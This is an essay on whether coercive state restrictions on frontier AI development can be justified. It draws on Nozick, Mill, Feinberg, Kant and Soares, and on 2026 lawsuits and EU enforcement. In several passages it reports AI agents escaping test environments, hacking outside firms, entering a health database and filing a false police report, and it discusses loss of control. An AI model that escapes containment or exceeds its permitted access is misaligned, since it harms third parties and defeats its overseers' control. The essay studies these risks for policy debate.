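# Can Restricting AI Development by Force Be Justified? The Case, the Cynical Objection and the Replies

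## What does it mean to restrict AI development by force?

A restriction on AI development is a binding legal limit on building, training or releasing AI systems. Such limits range from a duty to report accidents to a complete ban on some kinds of system. Most of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable systems of their time. A handful of companies train them on tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, and the computing power these chips supply is called compute. People who want limits fear that frontier models will help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or escape their developers' control. The gravest of these fears concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

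A government that sets a limit has to be ready to enforce it. Its courts and police can fine a company, seize its property and imprison its managers. No common court has authority over other countries, and some proposals go as far as using military force against them. The question of whether governments may restrict AI is therefore also about coercion, which means making someone act, or not act, by force or by a credible threat of a penalty. This became a practical matter in 2026, when the European Union gained the power to fine the developers of the largest models, and several American states and a group of nonprofits asked courts to stop the development of new ones.

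### Threats and direct force

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the most influential modern analysis of coercion in 1969. In the simplified form that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, it comes to six conditions. With a state in the role of the coercer and a company in the role of the coerced, they run as follows:

1. The state aims to keep the company from choosing some action, such as training a model above a certain size.
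2. The state sends the company a message.
3. According to the message, the state will respond to the action with something that makes it less attractive to the company than holding back.
4. The company finds the message credible.
5. The company holds back.
6. It does so at least partly to make the threatened response less likely.

The last condition, Nozick's sixth, can be hard for an outsider to check. In September 2026 the state of Florida, which was already suing OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, asked the judge to bar the company from developing new AI models without outside oversight. A spokesperson then said that OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models until it had further safeguards, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). Whether Florida coerced OpenAI depends partly on why the managers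 paused. The condition holds if they did so partly to head off a court order and fails if the order played no part in their reasons, but an outsider would see the same pause in either case.

Nozick also has to distinguish threats from offers, since both attach a consequence to a choice. He says a threat would leave the recipient worse off than in the normal course of events, and an offer would not. A fine for untested models is therefore a threat, while free computing time for companies that submit to tests is an offer, even if it changes their behaviour just as much.

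Nozick's analysis leaves out direct force. Someone who locks a door does not influence the will of the person behind it, and so does not coerce that person in his sense. Scott Anderson later rejected this view. His "enforcement approach" defines coercion as the use of a power to enforce decisions about what other people will or will not do, whether through threats or physical constraint. Anderson looks at what the coercer does and at the difference in power between the two sides, such as a police officer and a citizen. He can therefore call the criminal law coercive without identifying a particular act that somebody gave up because of it. Anderson's account seems better suited to AI law, because police who cut the power to a data centre plainly coerce its owners, even though they leave the owners nothing to decide.

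Other philosophers, including Cheyney Ryan, define coercion as wrongful, so rightful law enforcement would not count as coercion. This uses a definition to settle a question that needs an argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the most common view is probably that coercion has something wrong about it that other facts can outweigh. On that view, a state that fines an AI company owes it a reason, and may well have one.

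### How enforcement would proceed

Suppose a country forbids training an AI model with more than a fixed amount of compute, and one company decides to ignore the limit. The law is already a threat before any official acts. Most companies weigh the penalty against the gain and stay below the limit, so officials never have to do more than threaten them.

This company starts its training run. The regulator hears of it, perhaps from an employee or from the firm that rents out the data centre, and orders the company to stop. The company's lawyers reply that the limit is invalid, and the run goes on.

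The regulator then imposes a fine. A very rich company could treat a fixed sum as a cost of doing business, which is one reason legislators often set the maximum as a share of yearly turnover. If the company refuses to pay, the state can have the company's banks hand over the money, which requires the banks' cooperation but not the company's.

But losing money does not by itself end a training run. The regulator goes to court, where a judge orders the company to shut the run down and authorises officers to seize the chips. The officers enter the building, switch off the machines and seal them or carry them away. Physical force against people begins only if security guards bar the door and the police push past them. If the guards fight, the police fight back.

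The executives now defy the judge by resuming the run at a second site, which is contempt of court. In common-law countries such as the United States, a judge can jail people for contempt, either until they obey or for a fixed term as punishment. The executives go to prison for disobeying the court, though the compute law they first broke may have carried no prison sentence. They could have appealed at most stages, and at every stage before the last they could have avoided prison by stopping the run.

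Nozick and Anderson would describe this story differently. For Nozick, the order and the fine were failed attempts at coercion, because the company did not give in, and the seizure was a different kind of force. He would say the state coerced only the companies that read the law and stayed below the limit. For Anderson, the state exercised one coercive power throughout. Anderson's view fits an older tradition in legal philosophy. Hans Kelsen counted confiscating property as a coercive act, and J. R. Lucas took imprisonment as the model case of coercion, because it frustrates even a person who will not yield to any threat.

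### The range of restrictions

Proposals differ far more in what they forbid than in how a state would enforce them. In rough order of severity, they are:

1. Reporting: developers must disclose their safety procedures and tell the authorities about serious incidents.
2. Testing before release: developers must have a model examined for dangerous abilities before the public can use it, and the government can block the release.
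3. Licensing: nobody may build a model of a given kind without permission, which the authority can refuse or withdraw.
4. Limits on compute: nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of computing power.
5. A conditional pause: development beyond a certain point stops until developers meet a stated condition, such as showing that they can control their systems.
6. A global ban: states agree to forbid a kind of AI, such as superintelligence, everywhere, and enforce the ban on one another.

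The order is rough, because much depends on the details. A compute limit far above what companies plan to use for training would burden nobody, and a licensing office that took three years to process each application would amount to a pause.

California, New York and Illinois already have reporting laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes his company's support for these laws and argues that they are no longer enough. He wants the law to require outside testing of models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Under his proposal, which is based on American aircraft regulation, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He adds that stricter measures may become necessary if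 AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but expresses his own views, describes something closer to a licence. He thinks that if a private company's work carries a meaningful risk of killing everyone, the law should forbid that work until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. He also argues for "building the brakes", or making sure now that a pause will be possible if stronger evidence of danger arrives.

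*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) draws on a draft international agreement to describe how states could limit the compute used to train AI. They would prohibit training above a threshold, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that would let people build dangerous models with less compute. Companies could keep running existing models. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, applies the limit to training because it is much easier to police than use. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can afterwards run on a few.

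Voluntary promises do not belong on the list. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to commission outside safety checks when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, but the accord sets no compulsory timetable and no penalty for breaking it (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026). Voluntary agreements can also create legal trouble. In September, an antitrust suit centred on subscribers' interests alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division had agreed to slow AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A statute that binds every company would remove the need for a private agreement.

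### The European Union's powers

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of a restriction backed by penalties. Its rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products, became enforceable on August 2, 2026. Since then the European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission cannot jail anyone, but if a company does not pay, national authorities collect the fine like other debts, which can include seizing the company's assets.

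The Commission soon had occasion to use these powers, after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other firms. By mid-October its AI Office was looking into both companies. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls this the first test of enforcement. Formal proceedings could open in December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

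It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree, with some arguing that a research exemption covers a company's internal tests. If they are right, the Commission can keep a dangerous model off the market but has little control over the work that produces it. The Act would then fall near the second item on the list above, with a gap in its limits on development itself.

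### The lawsuit for a halt

In the United States, the federal government has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale for fear of falling behind China. Opponents of AI companies have turned to the courts instead. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They are asking for a court order (an injunction) that, according to EconoTimes, would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on the day of filing, and from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable ones. Such an order would halt the development of more capable systems at these companies, and while it lasted it would be stricter than anything in the AI Act.

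No California law forbids training advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies instead on the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the defendant companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. It starts with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from their confines at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform. It also alleges that agents entered an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It quotes the defendants' own leaders, including Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

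Courts are used to dealing with harms that have already happened, such as the incidents. The case for a complete halt rests mostly on harms that have not happened, and its legal basis there is weaker. Some lawyers had already voiced doubts in September that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe in advance, as Law360 reported in *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. The plaintiffs must also show that the companies have injured them in particular. They say they had to divert money and staff from other work, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

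The nonprofits have no power to fine or seize anything. But if they win, the court can enforce its order, and a company that trained a stronger model anyway would be in the same position as the imagined executives above. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October are asking for less, a conditional pause for one company. They want the court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that these are aligned with human values.

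### Two objections and three questions

A critic can describe any of these measures by its least flattering feature. This cynical framing takes two forms. The enforcement objection is that a restriction is suspect because it ultimately relies on violence, with armed officers dragging away people who only wanted to run computers. The American satirist P. J. O'Rourke famously made a general version of this argument. The motive objection is that a restriction is suspect because its supporters stand to gain money or power. For example, when the head of a leading AI company asks for compulsory testing, the critic points out that small rivals may find the tests harder to afford.

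Both descriptions can be accurate. How much they count against a law depends on which of three questions is under discussion, and people often confuse these questions.

One question is whether a restriction is justified, meaning that the harm it would prevent is serious and likely enough to warrant the coercion and losses it involves. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which permits force only to prevent harm to others, applies to this question. People who raise the enforcement objection are mainly disputing that the restriction is justified, since they treat the violence as a harm or a wrong that supporters have not counted.

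Whether a restriction is legitimate depends on who imposes it and by what right. Thomas Aquinas held that coercive power belongs to the whole people or to a public authority, never to private persons, and John Locke tied it to the consent of the governed. Saboteurs who wrecked a data centre would lack this right even if the model inside it was as dangerous as they believed. A law passed by a properly elected parliament can be legitimate and still be foolish. The motive objection is often a doubt about legitimacy, because if the companies have in effect written the rules, the public authority is using force on their behalf.

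Another question is whether the restriction would work. An injunction in San Francisco binds the five developers in the suit but does not stop a laboratory in China. Someone could think that frontier development ought to stop and still doubt that a single judge should decide this under a statute on unfair competition. Someone else could trust the judge but expect the research to move abroad.

The answers affect one another. A limit that fails to work can still do harm of its own, so an ineffective measure is hard to justify, however real the danger. Carlsmith carefully separates the questions. He thinks the case for restraint would be strong in a wiser and better coordinated world, and he is relatively hopeful about domestic regulation. But he has doubts about what actual governments could agree on and about how enforcement would concentrate power. He accepts that these problems could outweigh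 the benefits of every available form of restraint, even if AI remained seriously dangerous.

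## When may a state use force to stop a risky activity?

Hardly anyone denies that a state may use force against a factory owner who is poisoning other people's drinking water. The case for stopping an AI company from training a new model is different, because it rests on a harm that may never happen. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for exposing other people to a chance of harm without their consent, whether or not the harm happens. Risk imposition has proved much harder to fit into theories of liberty and rights than harm itself.

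### Mill's harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that preventing harm to others can justify using force against a person, but that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". A state would break this harm principle if it banned AI companions only because it thought adults would be happier with human friends.

Mill's principle covers risk as well as harm. He says that "a definite risk of damage", to one person or to the public, moves a case from the province of liberty to that of morality or law. For example, nobody should go to prison simply for being drunk, but the state should punish a policeman who is drunk on duty, presumably even if nothing goes wrong. Mill contrasts such cases with what he calls contingent or constructive injury, where someone breaks no specific duty to the public and perceptibly hurts no identifiable person except himself. He thinks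 society should tolerate this kind of injury for the sake of freedom.

The injuries that Mill wants society to tolerate are mild and indirect, like the loss to the public when someone neglects his health and becomes less useful. An AI system that might kill strangers poses a far more serious and direct risk. A sceptic about AI danger could still object that a catastrophe nobody can describe in detail is not a definite risk. "Definite" seems to require at least a known way the harm could come about and some evidence that it could. The fear that AI agents will break into other people's computers easily meets this standard, since agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have already done so. The fear of a superintelligence meets it less easily, because nobody has built one yet.

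Even a definite risk of harm does not always justify force. For Mill, harm to others gives society jurisdiction, but whether interfering would promote the general welfare is then open to discussion. He later warns against assuming that damage, or the probability of damage, always justifies interference just because nothing else can. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* connects this warning with his example of people who lose out in competition. On its reading, they suffer a real harm but have no right to protection from it. A programmer who loses work to an AI system is in much the same position, so for Mill, unemployment alone would be a poor reason to ban the system.

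The wording of the principle also matters, as Duff and Marshall (2015) point out. One version lets the law forbid conduct if forbidding it will prevent harm, while another lets the law forbid only conduct that itself causes or risks harm. A developer whose model is perfectly safe but who fails to send the regulator a report endangers nobody, so a penalty is hard to defend under the second version. It is easy to defend under the first, because a reporting duty that binds every developer helps the regulator find the dangerous ones.

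### Feinberg's rules for weighing a risk

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote four volumes to make Mill's principle precise enough for a legislature to use. In the first, *Harm to Others* (1984), he defined a harm as a setback to someone's interests that also violates that person's rights, a definition he sums up in the third, *Harm to Self* (1986). A company that loses its customers to a better chatbot suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged it. People who freely agree to a risk have no complaint either. *Harm Principles* explains that Feinberg also starts from a presumption in favour of liberty, which the need to prevent harm to others can rebut. Those who want a restriction must therefore argue for it.

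*Harm to Others* gives legislators rules for harms that may never happen. The main ones are:

1. The graver a possible harm, the less probable it has to be to justify a prohibition.
2. The more probable a harm, the less grave it has to be.
3. The more valuable the risky activity is, to the person doing it and to others, the more risk it may carry.

Arguments about AI rely mostly on the first rule. One crude way to apply it is to multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of deaths. A one in 100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people then counts the same as the certain death of 80,000. On the other side, AI companies appeal to the third rule when they talk about curing diseases.

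In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg adds that whether a risk is reasonable depends partly on whether it is necessary. It may be reasonable to drive fast to get a woman in labour to the hospital, but less so if there is a safer way to get her there. He is writing about risks that people take with their own lives, where he thinks the value of the goal is an intimately personal matter. Only a climber can decide how much the summit of Everest is worth to her. AI developers are also risking other people's lives, and they have no special authority to decide how much a faster cure, or their own revenue, is worth to those people.

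The question of necessity applies to AI. Carlsmith discusses the physicist Anthony Aguirre's proposal to build AI tools instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. If such tools could supply most of the benefits, the extra risk of more general systems would be hard to defend. Carlsmith suspects that people would have to give up more than Aguirre hopes.

Feinberg's definition of harm also limits how his principle applies to extinction. He thinks a person can harm people who are not yet conceived if they later exist and suffer for it. If everyone dies, later generations never exist, so on his account nobody harms them. Extinction harms the people alive at the time, because their deaths defeat their interests. Anyone who also wants to count the loss of humanity's future needs a further moral premise.

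### The trouble with "or risks harm"

The rules assume that the state may forbid conduct that only risks harm. Every legal system does this through what the legal philosopher Husak, in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, calls nonconsummate offences. A person can commit these without harming anyone, for example by attempting theft or owning burglar's tools. Husak thinks even this small extension from harm to risk could undo Feinberg's whole project, because almost any conduct risks some harm. People who drop out of school are arguably more likely to commit crimes later, so a state could use the same reasoning to punish dropping out.

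The usual solution is to let the state forbid only unreasonable risks. Deciding which risks are unreasonable requires weighing the risk-taker's interests against those of the possible victims.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to act against the possibility that AI will wipe out humanity, even without an agreed probability. They rely on the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law. It holds that where delay could have irreversible consequences, governments should not put off preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain. They combine this principle with the right to life, which they think requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

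They admit that scientists disagree about the size of the danger, and base their case on its being above zero and possibly enormous. This seems enough to oblige a government to investigate and prepare, but it does not help much in choosing between a reporting requirement and a global ban. Almost any powerful new technology carries some risk of a terrible outcome, and a ban on it might too. To compare measures, a legislature needs at least a rough idea of how likely the harm is.

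### Why pure risk is hard for theories of rights

Many philosophers distrust this kind of weighing. They think people have rights, such as the right not to be killed, that hold even when violating them would benefit society. But it is unclear whether these rights include a right not to be put at risk.

Imagine that a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the stranger never finds out. The police could surely have used force to stop the man, though it is hard to say what harm he did. Bowen, who discusses a similar case, notes that theorising would be easier if the risk itself were a harm, because many people think that preventing harm is what makes it legitimate to exert power over others.

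Two simple views about when a risk violates someone's rights have implausible consequences. If people have a right against every risk of death, then every driver violates the rights of every pedestrian she passes, and the state would have to forbid driving. If nobody's rights are violated until someone is hurt, then the man with the revolver violated no right when the gun clicked, and the police would have needed some other reason to stop him.

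A fixed limit, say one chance in a thousand, avoids both results but has other problems. A man who played Russian roulette on strangers for fun, with one bullet in a 10,000-chamber gun, would stay below the limit, but most people would still want the police to stop him. Small risks also add up. If a thousand companies each imposed a separate risk of one in 10,000, all of them would comply, but together they would impose a risk of almost 10%. Feinberg found the same problem with pollution, where one factory may do almost no damage but a hundred may ruin a river. Husak reports that Feinberg thought the best answer was an agency that could grant, withhold and suspend licences.

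Husak himself gives up the idea that every justified prohibition protects someone from a violation of rights. He asks whose right a man violates by running a school for bank robbers, when nobody knows which bank the pupils will rob, or whether they will rob any. He also argues that whether 55 miles an hour is reasonable on the New Jersey Turnpike and 60 is not depends on a balance of costs and benefits, and that the limit would change if cars became safer. A right whose content depends on costs and benefits cannot override them. Husak concludes that the state may forbid such conduct because it makes violations of rights more likely, even though it does not yet violate anyone's rights.

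This suits AI law fairly well, because a legislature could stop a dangerous training run without first showing that the developer had wronged any particular person. But opponents of AI development could no longer say that the public's right to safety defeats every economic argument, because the legislature would have to weigh the danger against the benefits.

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, tries to preserve this right by redefining risk. People usually measure risk by probability. Smith adds a measure based on what is normal, so that a harm counts as a serious risk if nothing unusual would have to happen to bring it about. When a careful driver hits a pedestrian, people look for an explanation, such as a failed brake, but they don't look for one when the revolver fires in Russian roulette. This would explain why driving is permissible and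 Russian roulette is not, even with a 10,000-chamber gun.

How AI is classified on this view depends on how well its makers understand it. An engineer who trusts current safety methods would regard an AI system that turned against its users as a malfunction, like the failed brake. Some researchers expect that a superintelligence built with today's methods would probably pursue goals nobody intended. They would not need a special explanation if it did, so they would see its developers as closer to the man with the revolver.

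### Nozick on prohibition and compensation

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is probably the best-known philosophical defence of libertarianism, the view that the state should do little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud. In its chapter on prohibition, compensation and risk, Nozick admits that the natural-rights tradition has no good account of how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation.

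He first asks why a society should forbid any harmful act if the person responsible pays full compensation afterwards. One of his answers is that people would live in fear if anyone could break their arms and then pay for it, and those who were never attacked would get no compensation for their fear. Another is that compensation only returns victims to where they were before, whereas in a voluntary sale they could have bargained for a share of the gain.

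A society cannot forbid everything that might hurt or frighten someone, and a ban can be a heavy burden on people who depend on the forbidden activity. Nozick considers an epileptic whom the law forbids to drive, although he might never have an accident. Nozick argues that the people made safer by the ban owe him compensation, perhaps the cost of taxis. He limits this duty to activities that almost everyone engages in and that matter in people's lives. On his view, nobody has to compensate a man for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on others, or a manufacturer for forbidding an unusually dangerous process.

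Training frontier models looks much more like the dangerous process than like driving, because only a handful of companies do it. Although Nozick was a libertarian, his principle would apparently let the public ban such training without compensating these companies, if the risk is high enough to justify a prohibition. But people who rely on AI in everyday life, such as a blind man who uses it to read his letters, would have a claim to compensation if a ban took it away.

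### Soares's bill for endangering everyone

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more demanding libertarian argument. He believes AI developers owe everyone they endanger compensation before anything goes wrong.

Soares starts with a factory whose lead dust threatens a neighbour's child. A libertarian who dislikes bans can make the owner pay for the damage, and if the bill is high enough, the owner will switch to another metal. If the damage exceeds what the owner has, insurance can cover it. For example, if each of a hundred firms has a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times its wealth, each can pay a tenth of its wealth into a pool, which will on average cover the damage. Soares regards taking such a risk without insurance as a form of theft, because the firm keeps the profit if all goes well and leaves the loss to others if it does not.

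Ordinary insurance doesn't work for the risk of extinction. An insurer would expect no claims afterwards, so it could sell the policy for almost nothing. Soares therefore wants developers to pay people in advance for the risk of killing them, as airlines might in theory pay the people they fly over.

The sums are simple. Suppose a developer's project has a 1% chance of killing every American, and value each life at $10 million, which is roughly the figure American agencies use in judging safety rules. The developer owes each person 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. With 340 million people, that comes to $34 trillion. Other risks give other bills:

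| Chance of killing everyone | Owed to each person | Owed to 340 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $34 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $3.4 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $340 billion |
| 1 in a million | $10 | $3.4 billion |

The cost of a 1% risk is larger than a year's output of the American economy, even though it leaves out everyone who lives outside the United States. A developer worth a trillion dollars could afford to impose a risk of about 0.03%. If anything, the method sets the price of larger risks too low, because economists derive the value of a life from small risks, such as those workers accept in exchange for extra pay in slightly more dangerous jobs. Few people who would take a one-in-10,000 chance of death for $1,000 would take a 50% chance of death for $5 million.

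But many people would accept less money because AI might also benefit them. Soares would let developers pay partly in shares of the value AI creates. One complication he raises is whether a company may borrow against benefits that a slightly slower and safer rival would have produced anyway.

The philosopher David McCarthy has suggested a similar idea, that imposing a risk is by itself enough to make someone liable. Critics objected that this does not fit negligence law, which normally makes careless people pay only if they injure someone. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend the theory and argue that the two are compatible. So one need not be a libertarian to accept Soares's first step, although a theory meant to explain ordinary accidents may not apply to a danger that threatens everyone at once.

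Soares would prefer to enforce the bill without violence, by having everyone refuse to trade with developers who do not pay. He does not think the world is organised well enough for that, so he supports a global shutdown enforced by states, as a last resort.

He seems right that a libertarian has no reason to let AI developers risk other people's lives without compensation. His argument is weaker as a practical guide, because the compensation owed is proportional to a probability that nobody knows. It falls from an impossible sum in the top row of the table to one that a large AI company could pay in the bottom row. Somebody has to choose which probability to use, and the developer has an obvious interest in choosing a low one. Someone might also refuse to accept the risk at any price. If rights are vetoes, paying everyone else does not make up for her refusal, but then a single objector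 could also ground every aeroplane.

### Kant on force against force

Immanuel Kant justified coercion by appealing to freedom rather than by weighing harms or setting prices. In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797) he argued that each person is entitled to be independent of other people's choices, as far as this is compatible with the same freedom for everyone under a universal law. Interfering with that freedom is wrong, and force that stops the interference is consistent with freedom because it is, in his phrase, a hindering of a hindrance to freedom. For example, a policeman may break down a kidnapper's door to free the prisoner.

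The argument is strongest when the danger is loss of power. Suppose an AI system, or a company that controlled one, took over the world's governments and then treated everyone kindly. If people became healthier and richer as a result, Mill's followers might struggle to identify the harm, but a Kantian would object at once that everyone's freedom now depended on someone else's permission.

It is less clear that a state may use force before anyone has been hindered, and a company that trains a model has not yet hindered anyone. A Kantian could reply that the company is already deciding, on its own, whether everyone else should take part in a gamble with their lives, which also seems to be what is wrong with playing Russian roulette on a sleeping man. But drivers also decide on their own to endanger pedestrians, and the Kantian has to explain how the company is different.

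The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people should be liable for risks that are not reciprocal. Motorists expose one another to roughly the same dangers under the same rules, but a pilot exposes the people on the ground to a danger they do not impose on him. Frontier AI is closer to the pilot's case, since hardly anyone outside a few companies will ever train a frontier model. Kant would add that a public authority has to make the rules, because a private person who enforced his own view of a disputed risk would also be subjecting others to his choice.

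### Reasons that every citizen could accept

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that a state can properly coerce citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality only under a constitution whose essentials they can all, as free and equal, reasonably be expected to endorse. Gerald Gaus later applied a stricter test to particular laws, requiring that every reasonable citizen have sufficient reason to accept each of them. Philosophers call this approach public justification.

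The requirement that laws be justified by reasons all reasonable citizens can accept rules out some arguments for restricting AI. A legislator who wants to ban thinking machines because only God may create minds is offering a reason that many reasonable citizens cannot accept. The danger that a model will help someone make a virus meets the requirement, because almost everyone has reason to avoid dying in an epidemic, but people disagree about how large that danger is. Gaus presumes in favour of liberty, so his test may block a ban if a well-informed sceptic has good grounds to reject it.

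Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss the related problem of who should decide the values that AI systems follow. If people knew which values were correct, they could justify imposing them on that basis. Because reasonable people disagree, supporters of democratic methods hope to justify the choice by giving everyone affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that voting alone is enough, and suggest combining it with expert judgement and institutional safeguards. The same reasoning could apply to a law against dangerous AI training. Experts would estimate the risk, and an elected legislature would decide how much of it the public should bear.

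Opinion polls give weak evidence of what citizens could accept. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on superhuman AI, commissioned another American poll that year, in which 64% said that nobody should develop such AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

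Not everyone agrees with the majority, and people who favour safety in a survey may not have thought about fines and prison. Still, Mill's argument in *On Liberty* supports giving these answers some weight. He thought majorities were quite likely to be wrong about how other people should live, but more often right about conduct that affects themselves, because they then only have to judge their own interests.

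### Aircraft, drugs, reactors and chemical weapons

Most people who argue about AI already accept some coercion against risky technologies, so one can ask which features of those technologies justify force and whether AI shares them.

| Technology | Who bears the risk | How well experts can measure it | What the law typically does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Passengers, who choose to fly, and people below, who do not | Very well, from tests and a long accident record | Requires certification before an aircraft carries passengers |
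| Medicines | Patients, who consent but cannot judge the drug themselves | Fairly well, from trials on people | Requires permission for trials and approval before sale |
| Nuclear reactors | Neighbours, mostly without their consent | Fairly well, from engineering analysis and few accidents | Requires a licence to build and to operate |
| Chemical weapons | The people attacked and anyone nearby | Very well, since they are made to kill | Forbids making and possessing them |
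| Frontier AI | Users, and possibly everyone | Poorly | Varies from almost nothing to reporting duties and the European Union's powers |

Several features of a risky activity seem to justify a state in using force to stop it. The risk falls on people who have not agreed to it or cannot judge it. The damage may be too great for the company responsible to repair, so suing afterwards is not enough. The company also profits from taking the risk and has a reason to underestimate it. Frontier AI has all of these features if the worst fears about it are even slightly plausible. Chemical weapons are still the easiest case because they are made to kill people, which is not why anyone builds a language model.

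The comparison also bears on when the law should step in. A chemist may make a new drug in a laboratory without asking permission, because the danger mostly begins when people take it. A reactor can contaminate a town during its first test, so the owner needs a licence before switching it on. Developing advanced AI looks more like operating a reactor in this respect, because the agents that hacked other firms in 2026 got out during internal tests, before any release. AI companies would prefer to be treated like the chemist, free to develop their systems and controlled only at release.

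Carlsmith compares AI with other industries to support his proposal for a neutral certifier. Developers would have to present a safety case, a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. He thinks that if a mistake in a company's argument could kill everyone, the argument should be at least as detailed as those for commercial flight or nuclear power. He also points out that solving coordination problems is one of the basic functions of a state. A cautious company that slows down alone may fall behind, but a law can slow all its domestic rivals too.

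A neutral certifier would also solve the problem with Soares's bill, because the company would no longer choose its own row of the table. But the certifier may not know which row to choose either. Aviation inspectors can bend a wing until it breaks and compare the result with the forces of a storm. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a very capable AI system will stay under control. Without one, an honest certifier might have to refuse everyone, and a pliable one might approve whatever the companies submitted. Carlsmith wants standards that developers can meet and that officials can revise as they learn more. He warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety, because waiting also has risks.

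Carlsmith grants that one can argue existing regulation of drugs, aircraft, banks and reactors is too zealous, and someone who thinks so could consistently oppose AI licensing too. It is harder to defend strict licensing for reactors and no control at all for frontier AI. Anyone who holds both views needs to believe that the danger from AI is very small, or that its usefulness outweighs that danger.

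### The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology

A serious objection, based on AI's usefulness, is that the state should regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. Economists call AI a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, because it can change almost every kind of work. The same model may help a doctor with a diagnosis and a criminal with a fraud. Governments made rules for wiring and power stations and punished people who misused the current, but they did not license electricity itself. Feinberg's third rule supports the objection, since few activities are as valuable as one that improves most of the others.

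In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill considers a similar problem, the sale of poisons. If people bought poison only to commit murder, he says, the state would be right to ban its manufacture and sale. But poisons also have innocent uses, and a ban would stop honest buyers too. He proposes warning labels and a register of who bought what and why. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, takes a similar approach to toxic chemicals. It allows a waterworks to keep chlorine for purifying water but prohibits an army from keeping it as a weapon.

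On misuse, these examples favour the objection. To deal with criminals who use AI for fraud, the state can pursue the criminals and ask companies to keep records, as Mill wanted pharmacists to do. But where misuse could kill millions, as with a biological weapon, punishment comes too late, so there is a good reason to test the model before release.

Loss of control is different, because the user's purpose no longer decides what happens. Unlike a barrel of chlorine, an AI system can leave the place where its operator put it, as the agents at OpenAI did. A law about uses can do little about a system that acts against the wishes of everyone who uses it. If that danger is real, the restriction has to apply to building or training the system.

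Such a restriction need not cover all AI. Most of AI's present value comes from existing models, and the compute limit that Barnett describes would leave these in use. The benefit to weigh against the danger is therefore that of having more capable systems sooner. This benefit may still be very large, especially for people who are ill now. But a defender of frontier development has to show that this benefit, rather than the general usefulness of AI, is worth the additional risk.

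## Is the danger great enough to justify the cost of delay?

### What experts think the risk is

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), warned on X that AI had a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity in the next ten years. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes and criticises his post. A colleague had resigned over similar concerns, according to *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in the same week Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback, said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

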